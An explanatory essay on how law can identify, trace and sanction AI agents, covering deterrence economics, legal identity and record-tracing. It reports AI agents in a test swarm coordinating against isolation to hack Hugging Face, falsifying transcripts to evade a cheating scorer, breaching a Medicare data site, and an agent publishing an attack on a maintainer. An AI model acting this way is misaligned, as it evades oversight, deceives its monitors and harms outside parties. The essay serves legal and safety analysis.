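# Identifying, tracing and sanctioning AI agents: what legal enforcement requires

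## What legal enforcement assumes about a wrongdoer

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world toward a goal with little step-by-step direction from a human. Such systems write and run software, negotiate with strangers and spend their users' money, and some of their actions break the law or leave other people worse off. The ordinary response is legal enforcement through lawsuits, fines, the loss of a licence and, in serious cases, prosecution. Legal enforcement developed around human beings and, later, companies. It assumes a wrongdoer whom somebody can name, connect to the act, find again months later and sanction. An AI agent can run without a name, exist in a thousand copies and vanish when its task ends, which makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Some legal scholars think it is enough to trace the humans behind an agent and hold them to account, while others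 think the law will also have to sanction agents themselves.

### Who is involved when an agent acts

Suppose a man asks a shopping app to buy him a used dishwasher for under $300 by Friday. The app runs on a *model*, a trained AI system defined by its weights (the numbers that training produces). Many agents can run from the same model. The company that built the model is its *developer*. The *deployer* is a different company, which runs the app, connected the model to second-hand marketplaces and a payment service, and offers the resulting agent to customers. The man is the *user* because he gives the agent its task. He is also the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If he were buying the dishwasher for the canteen at work, his employer would be the principal and he would be only the user.

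When he presses enter, the app starts an *instance* of the model, one running copy with its own prompt, memory and task. Other customers are running instances of the same model at the same moment. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to a running process on a computer. The paper describes instances as an abstraction, since one piece of hardware may run calculations for several of them in a single batch, but a useful one, because two instances of the same model can serve different people and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment. A single agent may also consist of many instances. One might search the listings for the dishwasher while another haggles and a third pays.

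Now suppose the agent tells eleven sellers that the sale is agreed, to keep the price down, then buys from the cheapest and drops the other ten without telling them. Nobody instructed it to do this. One of the ten had already turned away another buyer and paid $80 to hire a van.

### From harm to sanction

The seller will get her $80 back only if five things happen. First, she has to notice that somebody wronged her. To her, it looks like one more buyer changed his mind, and only someone who could read all eleven conversations would see the pattern. Second, she has to identify the actor who sent the messages, and she has only an account name. Third, someone has to establish, to a standard that a court or regulator accepts, which agent and which person are behind the act. This is called *attribution*. Suspecting that the messages came from a certain app is not enough if the app's owner denies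 it and keeps no logs. Fourth, someone has to find the same actor again when the claim comes to a hearing, perhaps a year later. This requires *persistence*, which means that the actor continues to exist under the same identity for long enough. Finally, the court has to impose a sanction that leaves the actor worse off.

With human wrongdoers, much of this is already in place because a person has one body. The shoplifter on camera, the defendant in court and the inmate in the cell are the same physical object, and nobody has to prove that the inmate did not split in two. Companies have no body, and they sometimes escape at the persistence stage by selling everything they own, passing the money to their shareholders and dissolving. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that most US states have a doctrine against this. For a short time after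 the dissolution, the former shareholders remain liable for the company's debts.

A failure at any one step means no sanction, so the overall chance of a sanction is the product of the chances of success at each step. In an invented example, victims notice 80% of such acts and identify the actor in 75% of those. The evidence holds up in 80% of the cases where the actor is identified, and the court can still reach the actor in 62.5% of the cases that remain. The overall chance of a sanction is then 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.625, or 30%. If victims could identify the actor in only 25% of the cases they notice and nothing else changed, the chance would drop to 10%.

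### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists fold the whole sequence into one number. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, measures the probability of a sanction as the share of all offences that end in a conviction, so an offence that nobody noticed lowers it just as much as an acquittal does. He treats the offender as someone making a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources elsewhere. Write *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment in money terms, *Y* for the income from the offence and *U* for the person's utility. The expected utility of the offence is then

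*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is simply money and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. If *Y* stands for the gain over and above what honest work would have brought, the offence stops paying when

*p* × *f* > gain.

Suppose an act brings in $10,000 and carries a fine of $50,000. If the chance of a sanction is 30%, the expected fine is $15,000, more than the act brings in, so the fine deters. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected fine is $5,000 and the act is profitable. The legislature would then have to raise the fine above $100,000 to deter it.

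Catching offenders costs money, while raising the punishment in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to reduce the chance of punishment toward zero and raise the punishment to match. He sees something like this in England and similar countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where the authorities caught few offenders but punished them harshly. But offenders may not be risk-neutral. People who like risk respond more to a change in the odds than to an equal percentage change in the punishment, and the estimates he cites, for seven felonies across US states, mostly fit that pattern. Those estimates concern burglars and car thieves in the 1960s, so they are weak evidence about companies and no evidence about software.

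### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

A heavier fine also fails because a court can only take what the wrongdoer has. Suppose the wrongdoer in the example owns $60,000 in all, including the proceeds. At a 10% chance of a sanction, a fine of $100,000 has an expected cost of $6,000, and so does a fine of $10 million. With those assets, no fine could deter the wrongdoer unless the chance of a sanction exceeded one in six.

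Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* when it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would a $30,000 one. Such a person will therefore take up activities whose risks outweigh their benefits, and will take too little care when doing them. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

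An owner who has too little money to pay for an accident may take too little care to prevent it. Suppose $2,000 of effort would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The effort saves $5,000 in expected losses, so it is worth making. But an owner with only $30,000 to lose saves just 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so he does not make it. That is the outcome under *strict liability*, where an injurer pays for every accident he causes. Under a *negligence* rule, he pays only if he took less than due care, so the same effort removes his entire 10% risk of losing $30,000. That is worth $3,000 to him, so he makes the effort. Shavell concluded that the problem is less pronounced under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan doubt that this holds in general, because a careless injurer can often avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Carelessness then exposes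 the owner only to the extra 5% risk, so the effort again saves him just $1,500 and he does not make it.

They also separate two failures that earlier writers had treated as one. A wrongdoer who might never be brought to court pays, on average, only a fraction of the harm. A wrongdoer with too little money pays in full up to the value of their assets and nothing beyond that. Courts can correct for the first failure by multiplying the award, which is the usual economic case for punitive damages, but a larger award cannot make wrongdoers pay more than they have. The correction therefore fails when a wrongdoer is both hard to catch and poor, as in the $60,000 case above. AI agents make both failures more likely. Anonymity lowers the odds of a sanction. AI agents are also not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues observe, so a court could take nothing from the dishwasher agent itself, though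 its deployer may have plenty of assets.

Shavell found a drawback in each available remedy. Compulsory liability insurance makes a party weigh the full expected harm, because the premium reflects it, but it improves care only where insurers can see how careful their customers are. Where they cannot, an insured party may take less care than an uninsured one with its own savings at stake. A minimum-asset rule excludes some parties who could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause, such as the operator of a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 and a remote worst case of several million. Shavell (2005) again found these weaknesses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A legislature can also extend liability to someone connected with the injurer, such as an employer, which reduces risk to the extent that the other party has money and can control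 the injurer. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it costs the public a great deal. Insurance and employer liability in particular work only if somebody already knows who the injurer is, because an insurer has to know whom it covers and a court has to know whose employee caused the harm before it can hold the employer liable.

### Deterrence, compensation and incapacitation

So far the aim has been deterrence, which makes the heaviest demands on the sequence. Every step has to work often enough, the wrongdoer has to expect it to work, and the wrongdoer has to weigh penalties when deciding how to act. Whether current AI agents do this is an open question. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite several experiments in which language models behaved much like the rational decision-makers in economics textbooks, and other work that disputes whether the models have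 stable preferences. They think the evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and expect that findings about one generation of models will not hold for the next.

Compensation needs much less, because someone other than the wrongdoer can pay the victim. Shavell treats it as a separate problem for this reason. Drivers can insure themselves against being hit by someone uninsured, and some US states run public funds for the same purpose. The marketplace in the dishwasher example could refund the seller's $80 from a pool that all its users pay into, without anyone having to identify the agent responsible. The refund would fully compensate her, but it would give the agent and its deployer no additional reason to behave well.

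Sanctions can also work by incapacitation, which means removing the wrongdoer's ability to do harm. In a broader treatment of public enforcement, Shavell lists it with rehabilitation and retribution among the functions of sanctions other than deterrence. Prison is the standard case because, as Becker remarks, an offender cannot commit offences outside while he is locked up. Striking a doctor off the register has a similar effect without imprisonment. Incapacitation works even if the wrongdoer has no money and does not respond to incentives, but it requires finding the right wrongdoer and keeping control of it. Shutting down one instance of the shopping agent achieves little if the app starts an identical one for the next customer.

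### Where legal identity comes from

The sequence relies throughout on names, addresses and records. Hadfield and Koh argue that states and cities created these once trade had grown beyond neighbours who knew one another by sight. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its people as early as the fourth century BCE to tax them, conscript them and put them to forced labour. In ancient Athens, only citizens could own land or bring a contract dispute to court, and a man counted as a citizen only once he was registered in his father's village unit. Today, states identify people through birth certificates, social security numbers and driving licences.

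*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how starting a lawsuit depends on this system. The person who sues must ordinarily use her real, registered name. The court must have authority over the defendant, which for an individual often depends on his registered home address, and delivering the papers to that address is generally enough to start the case. Companies have no natural name or home, so the law requires them to register. A company that does business in a US state must file the name of someone authorised to receive legal documents and an address where that person will receive them. A claimant can use this record to sue the company without having to find its shareholders.

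No comparable means of identification existed for AI agents when Hadfield and Koh wrote. This did little harm at first, because agents relied on their users' identities. Hadfield gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that in mid-2025 could not buy groceries or a plane ticket until the user had typed in a name and card details. Developers are working to remove that step so that agents can act for days without their users. Once it is gone, a seller will not have the name of anyone behind the agent.

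Hadfield and Koh see two ways to fill the gap. The law could require every agent that enters a transaction to have a registered human or company answerable for it, or it could make agents legal persons, able to sue and be sued, with assets that a court can seize. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a related distinction between thin and thick identity. *Thin identity* links an agent's action to a responsible human or organisation. *Thick identity* divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a sanction reaches the unit that acted. The paper cites the legal scholar Jack Balkin as representing an influential body of work. He holds that the only real question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, and on that view thin identity would be enough. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents already make countless decisions no human reviews,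 and that penalising the wrong AI system will not deter the one that did the harm. Both views require someone to establish which AI system acted, and Arbel and colleagues expect that to be unusually hard with systems that can copy themselves, split, merge, swarm and vanish.

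## Why it is hard to say which AI agent acted

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. An app built on Anthropic's model Claude offers to speed up a woman's slow home internet, and she taps "Yes". The app starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, while others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7, an imagined OpenAI model. A cluster of small, cheap agents running on Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, examines the router settings and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, coordinates with the rest. Twenty minutes later, Alexa announces that the connection could be 60% better and offers her the technical details, which she declines.

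Three months later, two FBI agents knock on her door. Her home network has been running through other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. At least one AI system had got into these networks by entering default passwords and then used them, which the FBI agents tell her is a felony. She asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, an AI-powered network-mapping service, and passed data back to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out new configurations together. At some point, an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

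### Whose agent, and which agent

To establish thin identity, the investigators need to know who sent the agent that approved the route. In one version of events, a single user bypassed the safeguards on a GPT-7 instance and told it to hijack home networks while posing as an optimisation service. The instance started fifteen Qwen agents to help, and they trapped a Claude agent that was doing legitimate work. In another version, nobody meant any harm, and one agent wrongly assured another that the routers were open to the public. A court cannot consider whether anyone was negligent until someone has linked that assurance to the person whose agent gave it.

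Thick identity concerns the AI systems themselves. The original Claude agent and its seventeen copies might be one agent or eighteen. The Qwen agents might be separate actors or parts of a larger one. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need an answer because the user of an AI agent is in a similar position to an employer whose worker attacks a customer. The law can punish the worker as well as the employer, because the employer often has no way of knowing what the worker intends, while the worker can prevent the attack by not committing it.

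### Six difficulties

Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to drawing these boundaries, beginning with swarms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a swarm that appeared in July 2026 during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Counting agents by model would include thousands that never found a way to exchange messages. Counting by instance gives about 700 separate attackers, but many of them took direction from one coordinating agent. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents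 that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. That looks like the behaviour of a single agent with many parts, although human volunteers also make sacrifices for a group and are not counted as one person.

Identifying the agent is even harder when different models cooperate. The home-network story involves systems from at least four companies, and their brand names don't reliably show which models they run on. Arbel and colleagues note that Amazon's Alexa already runs on a custom version of Claude, so two of the brands in the story may share a model. A single agent can also run on many models. In February 2026, an agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer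 who rejected the change, then found that the agent had published an article attacking him. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the person running the agent later came forward anonymously and said it switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

The same agent shows how gradual replacement can blur identity, as in the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship. MJ Rathbun began each session without memories and read a set of files to recover its personality and history. One of these files, known in the software as its "soul", included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator could not say when the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file. If the agent added them,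 the agent that attacked Shambaugh had a different temperament from the one the operator had started, even though the name and blog stayed the same. An agent can also receive new weights or a new prompt. Arbel and colleagues see no general rule for how much an agent can change in these ways and still be the same agent.

Agents can also appear and disappear much faster than an investigation moves. In the story, the Qwen agents did their work in twenty minutes and the FBI arrived three months later. In the Hugging Face case, many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR's investigators first went to OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July and worked mainly from messages and transcripts the agents had left. Other agents may run for years, so a rule that suits a twenty-minute helper may work badly for them.

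Unlike people, AI agents can be copied, which can make it hard to say which one acted. A copy can include the weights alone, the weights and the prompt, or the entire conversation so far. Suppose an agent promises a seller $250 for her dishwasher, and the deployer then copies it with the whole conversation. Both copies have a record of making the promise. If one copy keeps the promise and the other buys a dishwasher elsewhere, each has an equal claim to be the agent that promised. Some of the Hugging Face agents had exactly the same task as others. The agent that founded the main message board named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived, chose a name that also began with PHASEONE, and became the first agent's designated successor. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, and learned only on its third visit that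 it was an agent's name.

The last obstacle is that outsiders can observe very little of what matters. Researchers have only a limited ability to infer goals from a model's weights, so they mostly have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons. Shambaugh, the victim in the MJ Rathbun case, relied on public activity and a statement he could not verify. He put the odds at 75% that MJ Rathbun had written the attack without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved it, and 5% that no agent existed and a human had pretended to be one. METR had far better evidence in the Hugging Face case, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but its data missed a small share of the relevant activity. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and there was so much material that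 METR had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### What to count as one agent

Philosophers have long argued about what makes someone the same person over time. Some require physical continuity, which is of little use as a test for AI agents because a single conversation may move between chips in different data centres. Arbel and colleagues find more help in a psychological approach, going back to John Locke, in which mental states belong to the same thinker if they interact in the right way. They adapt this approach to behaviour, counting a collection of AI systems as one agent if it acts as though it had one coherent set of goals, whether or not it is conscious.

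Even a single conversation may lack the continuity needed to count as the work of one agent. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites Derek Parfit for the common view that a person persists through memories, beliefs, desires and character. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that a language model has nothing comparable, because it produces text one small piece at a time and only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also carry internal data forward from earlier steps. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than today's largest models, the step that processes the 101st piece of text draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from the previous 100. This is a good reason to treat one model's work in one conversation as a unit, but it doesn't help decide whether seventeen conversations that share a goal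 are the work of one agent.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to the hardware or the model. As Beckmann and Butlin describe his view, this entity survives even if the company switches to a different model halfway through. This is convenient for an investigator because a conversation leaves a readable record, but a change of speaker may not be visible in it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers removed the instructions that kept an agent in its persona, the character, with a name and traits, that a model adopts. Some agents kept giving apparently appropriate replies but, when asked who was talking, identified themselves as the underlying model or software. A long, rich conversation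 could keep the persona going for a while, whereas a short automated exchange could let it lapse. The experiments show that an unbroken conversation does not prove the same persona is still acting, though they do not show that a different agent had taken over, since what an agent calls itself is weak evidence about its goals.

A persona can also extend beyond one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, then behaved malevolently in unrelated settings. An investigator who looked at each conversation separately would miss what the incidents had in common.

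| Unit | What it makes easy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Finding the developer and spotting a fault that every copy shares | Millions of unrelated users may rely on the same weights, and one agent may use several models |
| Instance | Matching an act to one prompt, memory and task | It may last only minutes, and other instances may share its goal |
| Conversation | Reading the instructions that led to an act | The model or persona may change partway through |
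| Persona | Explaining similar behaviour in unconnected conversations | It can lapse, and another agent can use the same name |
| Group with shared goals | Aiming a sanction at everything that pursued the goal | Outsiders cannot see goals directly, and the members keep changing |
| Account | Reporting an agent and cutting off its access | It does not reveal who or what is using it |

The account matters because it is often all a victim has. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the matplotlib case, identified the actor only as crabby-rathbun, an account on GitHub, the site where the matplotlib volunteers manage their code. People could refer to the agent by its account name, but they could not learn the operator's name from it.

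Biologists have similar trouble with Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Someone felling a trunk can treat it as an individual, since the others stay standing, while someone studying the roots would treat the whole grove as one organism. AI safety researchers have used Pando in online discussions to argue that AI systems have no single natural boundary either, and that assumptions drawn from human beings lead to opposite errors. People may assume that the instance in one conversation has more stable goals than it does. They may also overlook cooperation between instances that never exchange a message, because similar training can lead each to expect the others to act as it does, and a court looking for an agreement between them would find nothing in writing.

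Others prefer to ask what two AIs have in common instead of whether they are the same. Suppose one copy of a model writes software and another checks it for security flaws. The copies share their weights. They may also share a conversation, a store of notes, or training that rewarded them for a joint result, and they can share any one of these without the others. A company that wants an independent check should worry about the shared weights, since both copies may have the same hidden fault. An investigator tracing how a plan spread should start with any shared notes. Beckmann and Butlin likewise accept that there may be no single way of counting that is correct for every purpose.

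### Why companies cause less trouble

A company remains the same defendant even if all its shareholders, managers and employees change. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the ship of Theseus, except that the law has settled the puzzle by treating the company as one actor with its own name and property. Courts can hold a company responsible even when nobody knows which employee did wrong. This encourages the company to supervise its staff and spares the victim an investigation that the company is better placed to carry out.

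This arrangement depends on people whom others can tell apart. To decide whether a company has acted, a court can identify the directors the shareholders elected, the managers the directors hired and the employees the managers hired, all of them human beings with bodies and names. It can then ask whether the employee's act was part of the job. In the home network, the same search would end with a Qwen agent that has vanished and a build of Claude that nobody recognises. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that the law create the boundary itself, through a legal entity called an A-corp that humans own and AI agents run.

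### When it is enough to know whose agent it was

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had launched all the agents that METR studied, so a victim seeking compensation would not have to establish where PHASEONE10841 ended and its successor began. The matplotlib case was nearly the opposite, because everyone could identify the account that had acted, but Shambaugh did not know whom to hold responsible. The woman in the home-network story knows neither which agent acted nor whom to hold responsible.

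A court can answer many legal questions by identifying only the person or organisation behind the agent. When deciding who must pay for damage, or whether an agent's provider held a required licence, it can treat everything one company runs as a single unit. If several companies' agents contributed to the harm, the court has to distinguish MeshBoost's agents from the householder's. It has to distinguish between copies of Claude only if they were working for different people.

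Other questions require identifying the agent itself. A platform that wants to remove a dangerous agent without cutting off every customer who uses the same model has to know which instances to stop, and what memory or instructions would bring the behaviour back. The same difficulty arises under California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to assess the risk of a model evading their control. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the law does not explain how to attribute an escape when the model runs as millions of instances. Any penalty on an agent's own assets would also require identifying the agent.

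Scholars disagree about how often the law will have to impose such penalties. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, who argues that agents still consult humans so often that there is little reason to recognise them as legal persons. They reply that this already feels dated, because agents complete ever longer tasks without help. MJ Rathbun's operator described giving the agent this kind of independence, sending replies of five to ten words and telling it to respond to people without asking. But the operator chose to leave the agent unsupervised, and a court that knew the operator's name could ask whether that choice was negligent without first deciding MJ Rathbun's legal status.

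## Tracing an agent's action to a person

Shambaugh never learned the legal name of MJ Rathbun's operator. To sue over the article, he would have had to get that name from businesses the agent had dealt with. An investigator in this position follows records from the network address the agent used, through its platform account, the model provider's logs and the payment for the model service, to a named person. Different businesses usually hold these records, and most will not hand them over without a legal order.

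Agents rarely identify themselves, which would make tracing easier. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents using public documents and information from developers. Most did not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they were AI. At least six used browser details and network addresses that made their visits look like a person's. A seller who gets a message from such an agent has no reason to look for an AI company. Even if the agent disclosed that it was AI, that alone would not tell her who operated it. MJ Rathbun's website described it as an AI agent, but this did not help anyone find the operator.

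### Following the records

Tracing often starts with a network address. Each time an agent contacts a website, the site can log the time and the address the request came from. Public registries show which internet provider or cloud company controls the address, and that company may have records of which customer was using it. No general US law requires internet providers to keep such records, and many delete them after some months. The address also may not identify the person behind the agent, because several households may share one, a relay service can substitute its own address for the customer's, and an agent running in a rented data centre shows only the data centre's address.

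Even a correct match identifies only the person who pays for the connection. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued a man because someone had downloaded its film through his internet service. Other people could use the service, which was at an adult foster care home. A US appeals court held that being the subscriber was not enough to support a plausible claim against him.

If the agent used an account, the platform may hold an email address, a phone number and a list of logins. Chan and colleagues point out that when a service requires users to log in, it attributes an agent's actions to its user by default, although some services have only a pseudonym for the user. They found no comparable system for dealings between agents. If the dishwasher seller had also used an agent, the two agents could have agreed a sale without either side checking who the other agent was acting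 for.

Stolen accounts cause more trouble than pseudonyms because they lead to the wrong person. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes how its agents used login details that some Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. An investigator who relied on the account names would have accused those users.

The AI provider's logs are potentially the most valuable record, because they can show the user's instructions as well as which account they came from. A court may need those instructions to decide whether the user ordered the harmful act or merely failed to prevent it. But providers may not keep the logs for long. In 2025, when software called its models, OpenAI by default kept the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, unless the law required longer.

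The investigator also has to know which provider to ask, and an agent such as MJ Rathbun may use several. A website receives an agent's requests but not the identity of the model that produced them. Some operators run their agents on someone else's access to a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent designed to find AI services exposed on the internet and use them without paying. Symantec, a security company, captured its instructions with a decoy service. The provider's records then lead to the owner of the hijacked service or stolen key, and the operator stays anonymous. There may also be no provider to ask. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people can run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without oversight by the developer.

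Payment records are often the best link to a legal name, because banks have to check who their customers are. US banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, so a card payment to an AI provider can lead to a person long after the provider has deleted the prompts. Payment records don't identify an operator who uses a free service, a stolen card or cryptocurrency bought without an identity check. They also don't identify the operator of the agent Symantec found, because the victim pays for the computing.

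The holder of the bank account may not be the person who gave the agent its task. An employee may have used a company's account, or a teenager may have used a parent's. To find out who gave the task, an investigator may need to examine a computer or question witnesses, as in any other case.

### Asking a court for a name

A claimant who does not know the defendant's name can sue "John Doe". In US federal courts, she then asks the judge for permission to gather evidence earlier than the rules normally allow. If the judge agrees, she can send the platform a subpoena, a legal demand for records, for the account holder's details. Platforms commonly notify the user, who can ask the court, without giving his name, to block the subpoena.

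Judges are more cautious when the alleged wrong is speech, as it would be in Shambaugh's case, because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a claimant to identify the exact statements, produce evidence for each part of her claim and try to notify the anonymous author. The judge then weighs her need for the name against the author's right to remain anonymous. Delaware's Supreme Court dropped the weighing step in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) but still required evidence strong enough to take the claim to trial. Both courts had human authors in mind. If an agent wrote the article without direction, as Shambaugh thinks likely, a judge would first have to decide whether the operator can claim protection for words he neither wrote nor asked for.

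English courts can make a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1974 case. It requires a business mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. Such an order could cover a platform that hosted the article, and also an AI provider if the claimant could show that the agent had used its model.

Police and prosecutors have stronger tools than private claimants. Under the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment from the companies the Act covers. They need a court order for other account records and, in practice, a warrant for the contents of messages. They can also make a company preserve its records for 90 days while they apply, and can extend this once. Private claimants can ask the same companies who a customer is, but the Act generally bars the companies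 from giving them the contents of messages. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote storage, and lawyers can still argue about how far it covers a conversation with an AI agent.

An investigator may not need an account name to identify a user. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported the first known federal warrant for user data from OpenAI. A suspect had told an undercover officer about two of his ChatGPT prompts, and the government asked OpenAI who had typed them. A company with searchable logs can answer such a request until it deletes the logs.

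Each court order may reveal only whom to ask next, so the delays add up. Suppose every order takes six weeks. The platform directs the claimant to a relay service, the relay service directs her to a cloud company, and the cloud company names the AI provider its customer used. She has spent 18 weeks finding out whom to ask for the prompts. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, it deleted the ones she needs about three months earlier. If one of the businesses is abroad, she may also have to go through a foreign court.

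Courts can stop the deletion if somebody asks in time. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. The European Union's AI Act will require businesses that use AI for certain high-risk purposes, such as hiring, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Even if the logs still exist, the seller who lost $80 on a van would spend more on the first court order than she could recover.

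### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the match

Nobody needed a court order to trace the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. By then it had more than 17,000 recorded events and had used its own AI agents to reconstruct what happened. It had a timeline and a list of the login credentials the attacker had touched, but it did not know which model the attacker was using, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

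OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unexpected behaviour in an internal test. OpenAI's staff traced some of the activity to a storage account on another company's service, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files there. When they asked Hugging Face about these, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, in its own investigation.

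Two companies had independently recorded the same credentials, which is strong evidence. Their records also matched on the storage account and the server name. OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear at that point whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

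The provider's records did not help trace the attack until someone knew what to look for in them. OpenAI's report says an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, led its staff to discover earlier misbehaviour by agents in the same kind of test. The staff on duty decided there was no need to stop the test. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only well after the victim had contained it and the FBI had been alerted.

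A court would also want to know how far it could trust the records. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents. METR's remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report or how OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR promised to say whether any redaction had affected its important conclusions. In September, PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relayed a Reuters report that six groups of outside investigators had found more than ten previously undisclosed websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate during a test. Outsiders could find these traces without OpenAI's help because they were on other people's websites.

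METR found that the agents researched ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check the transcripts for signs of cheating. In some places, a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR saw only small-scale falsification, and Hugging Face's separate records would still show the attack. But a defendant accused on the basis of a single transcript could reasonably ask for corroboration.

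The records were weaker at distinguishing one agent from another. Many of OpenAI's agents had shared a login to an internal service, so an entry under that login did not show which agent had made it. That gap matters only for thick identity, because OpenAI ran all the agents.

### A breach that the victim had not noticed

Unlike the victim in the Hugging Face case, the Australian government was not already looking for an attacker when OpenAI told it that an agent had broken into a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and on 18 June (19 June in Australia) the agent obtained both public and non-public data from the site.

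OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after it arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

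The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its past training incidents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and conceded that it should have told them much sooner. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

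By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors, which cost over $500,000 a day. Few deployers could afford a review on that scale, and a smaller deployer might not have kept the data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to the news agency Anadolu, Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned three organisations and tests going back to April. In these cases the developer was running the agents itself, so once it recognised the incident, it did not have to work out which customer was responsible.

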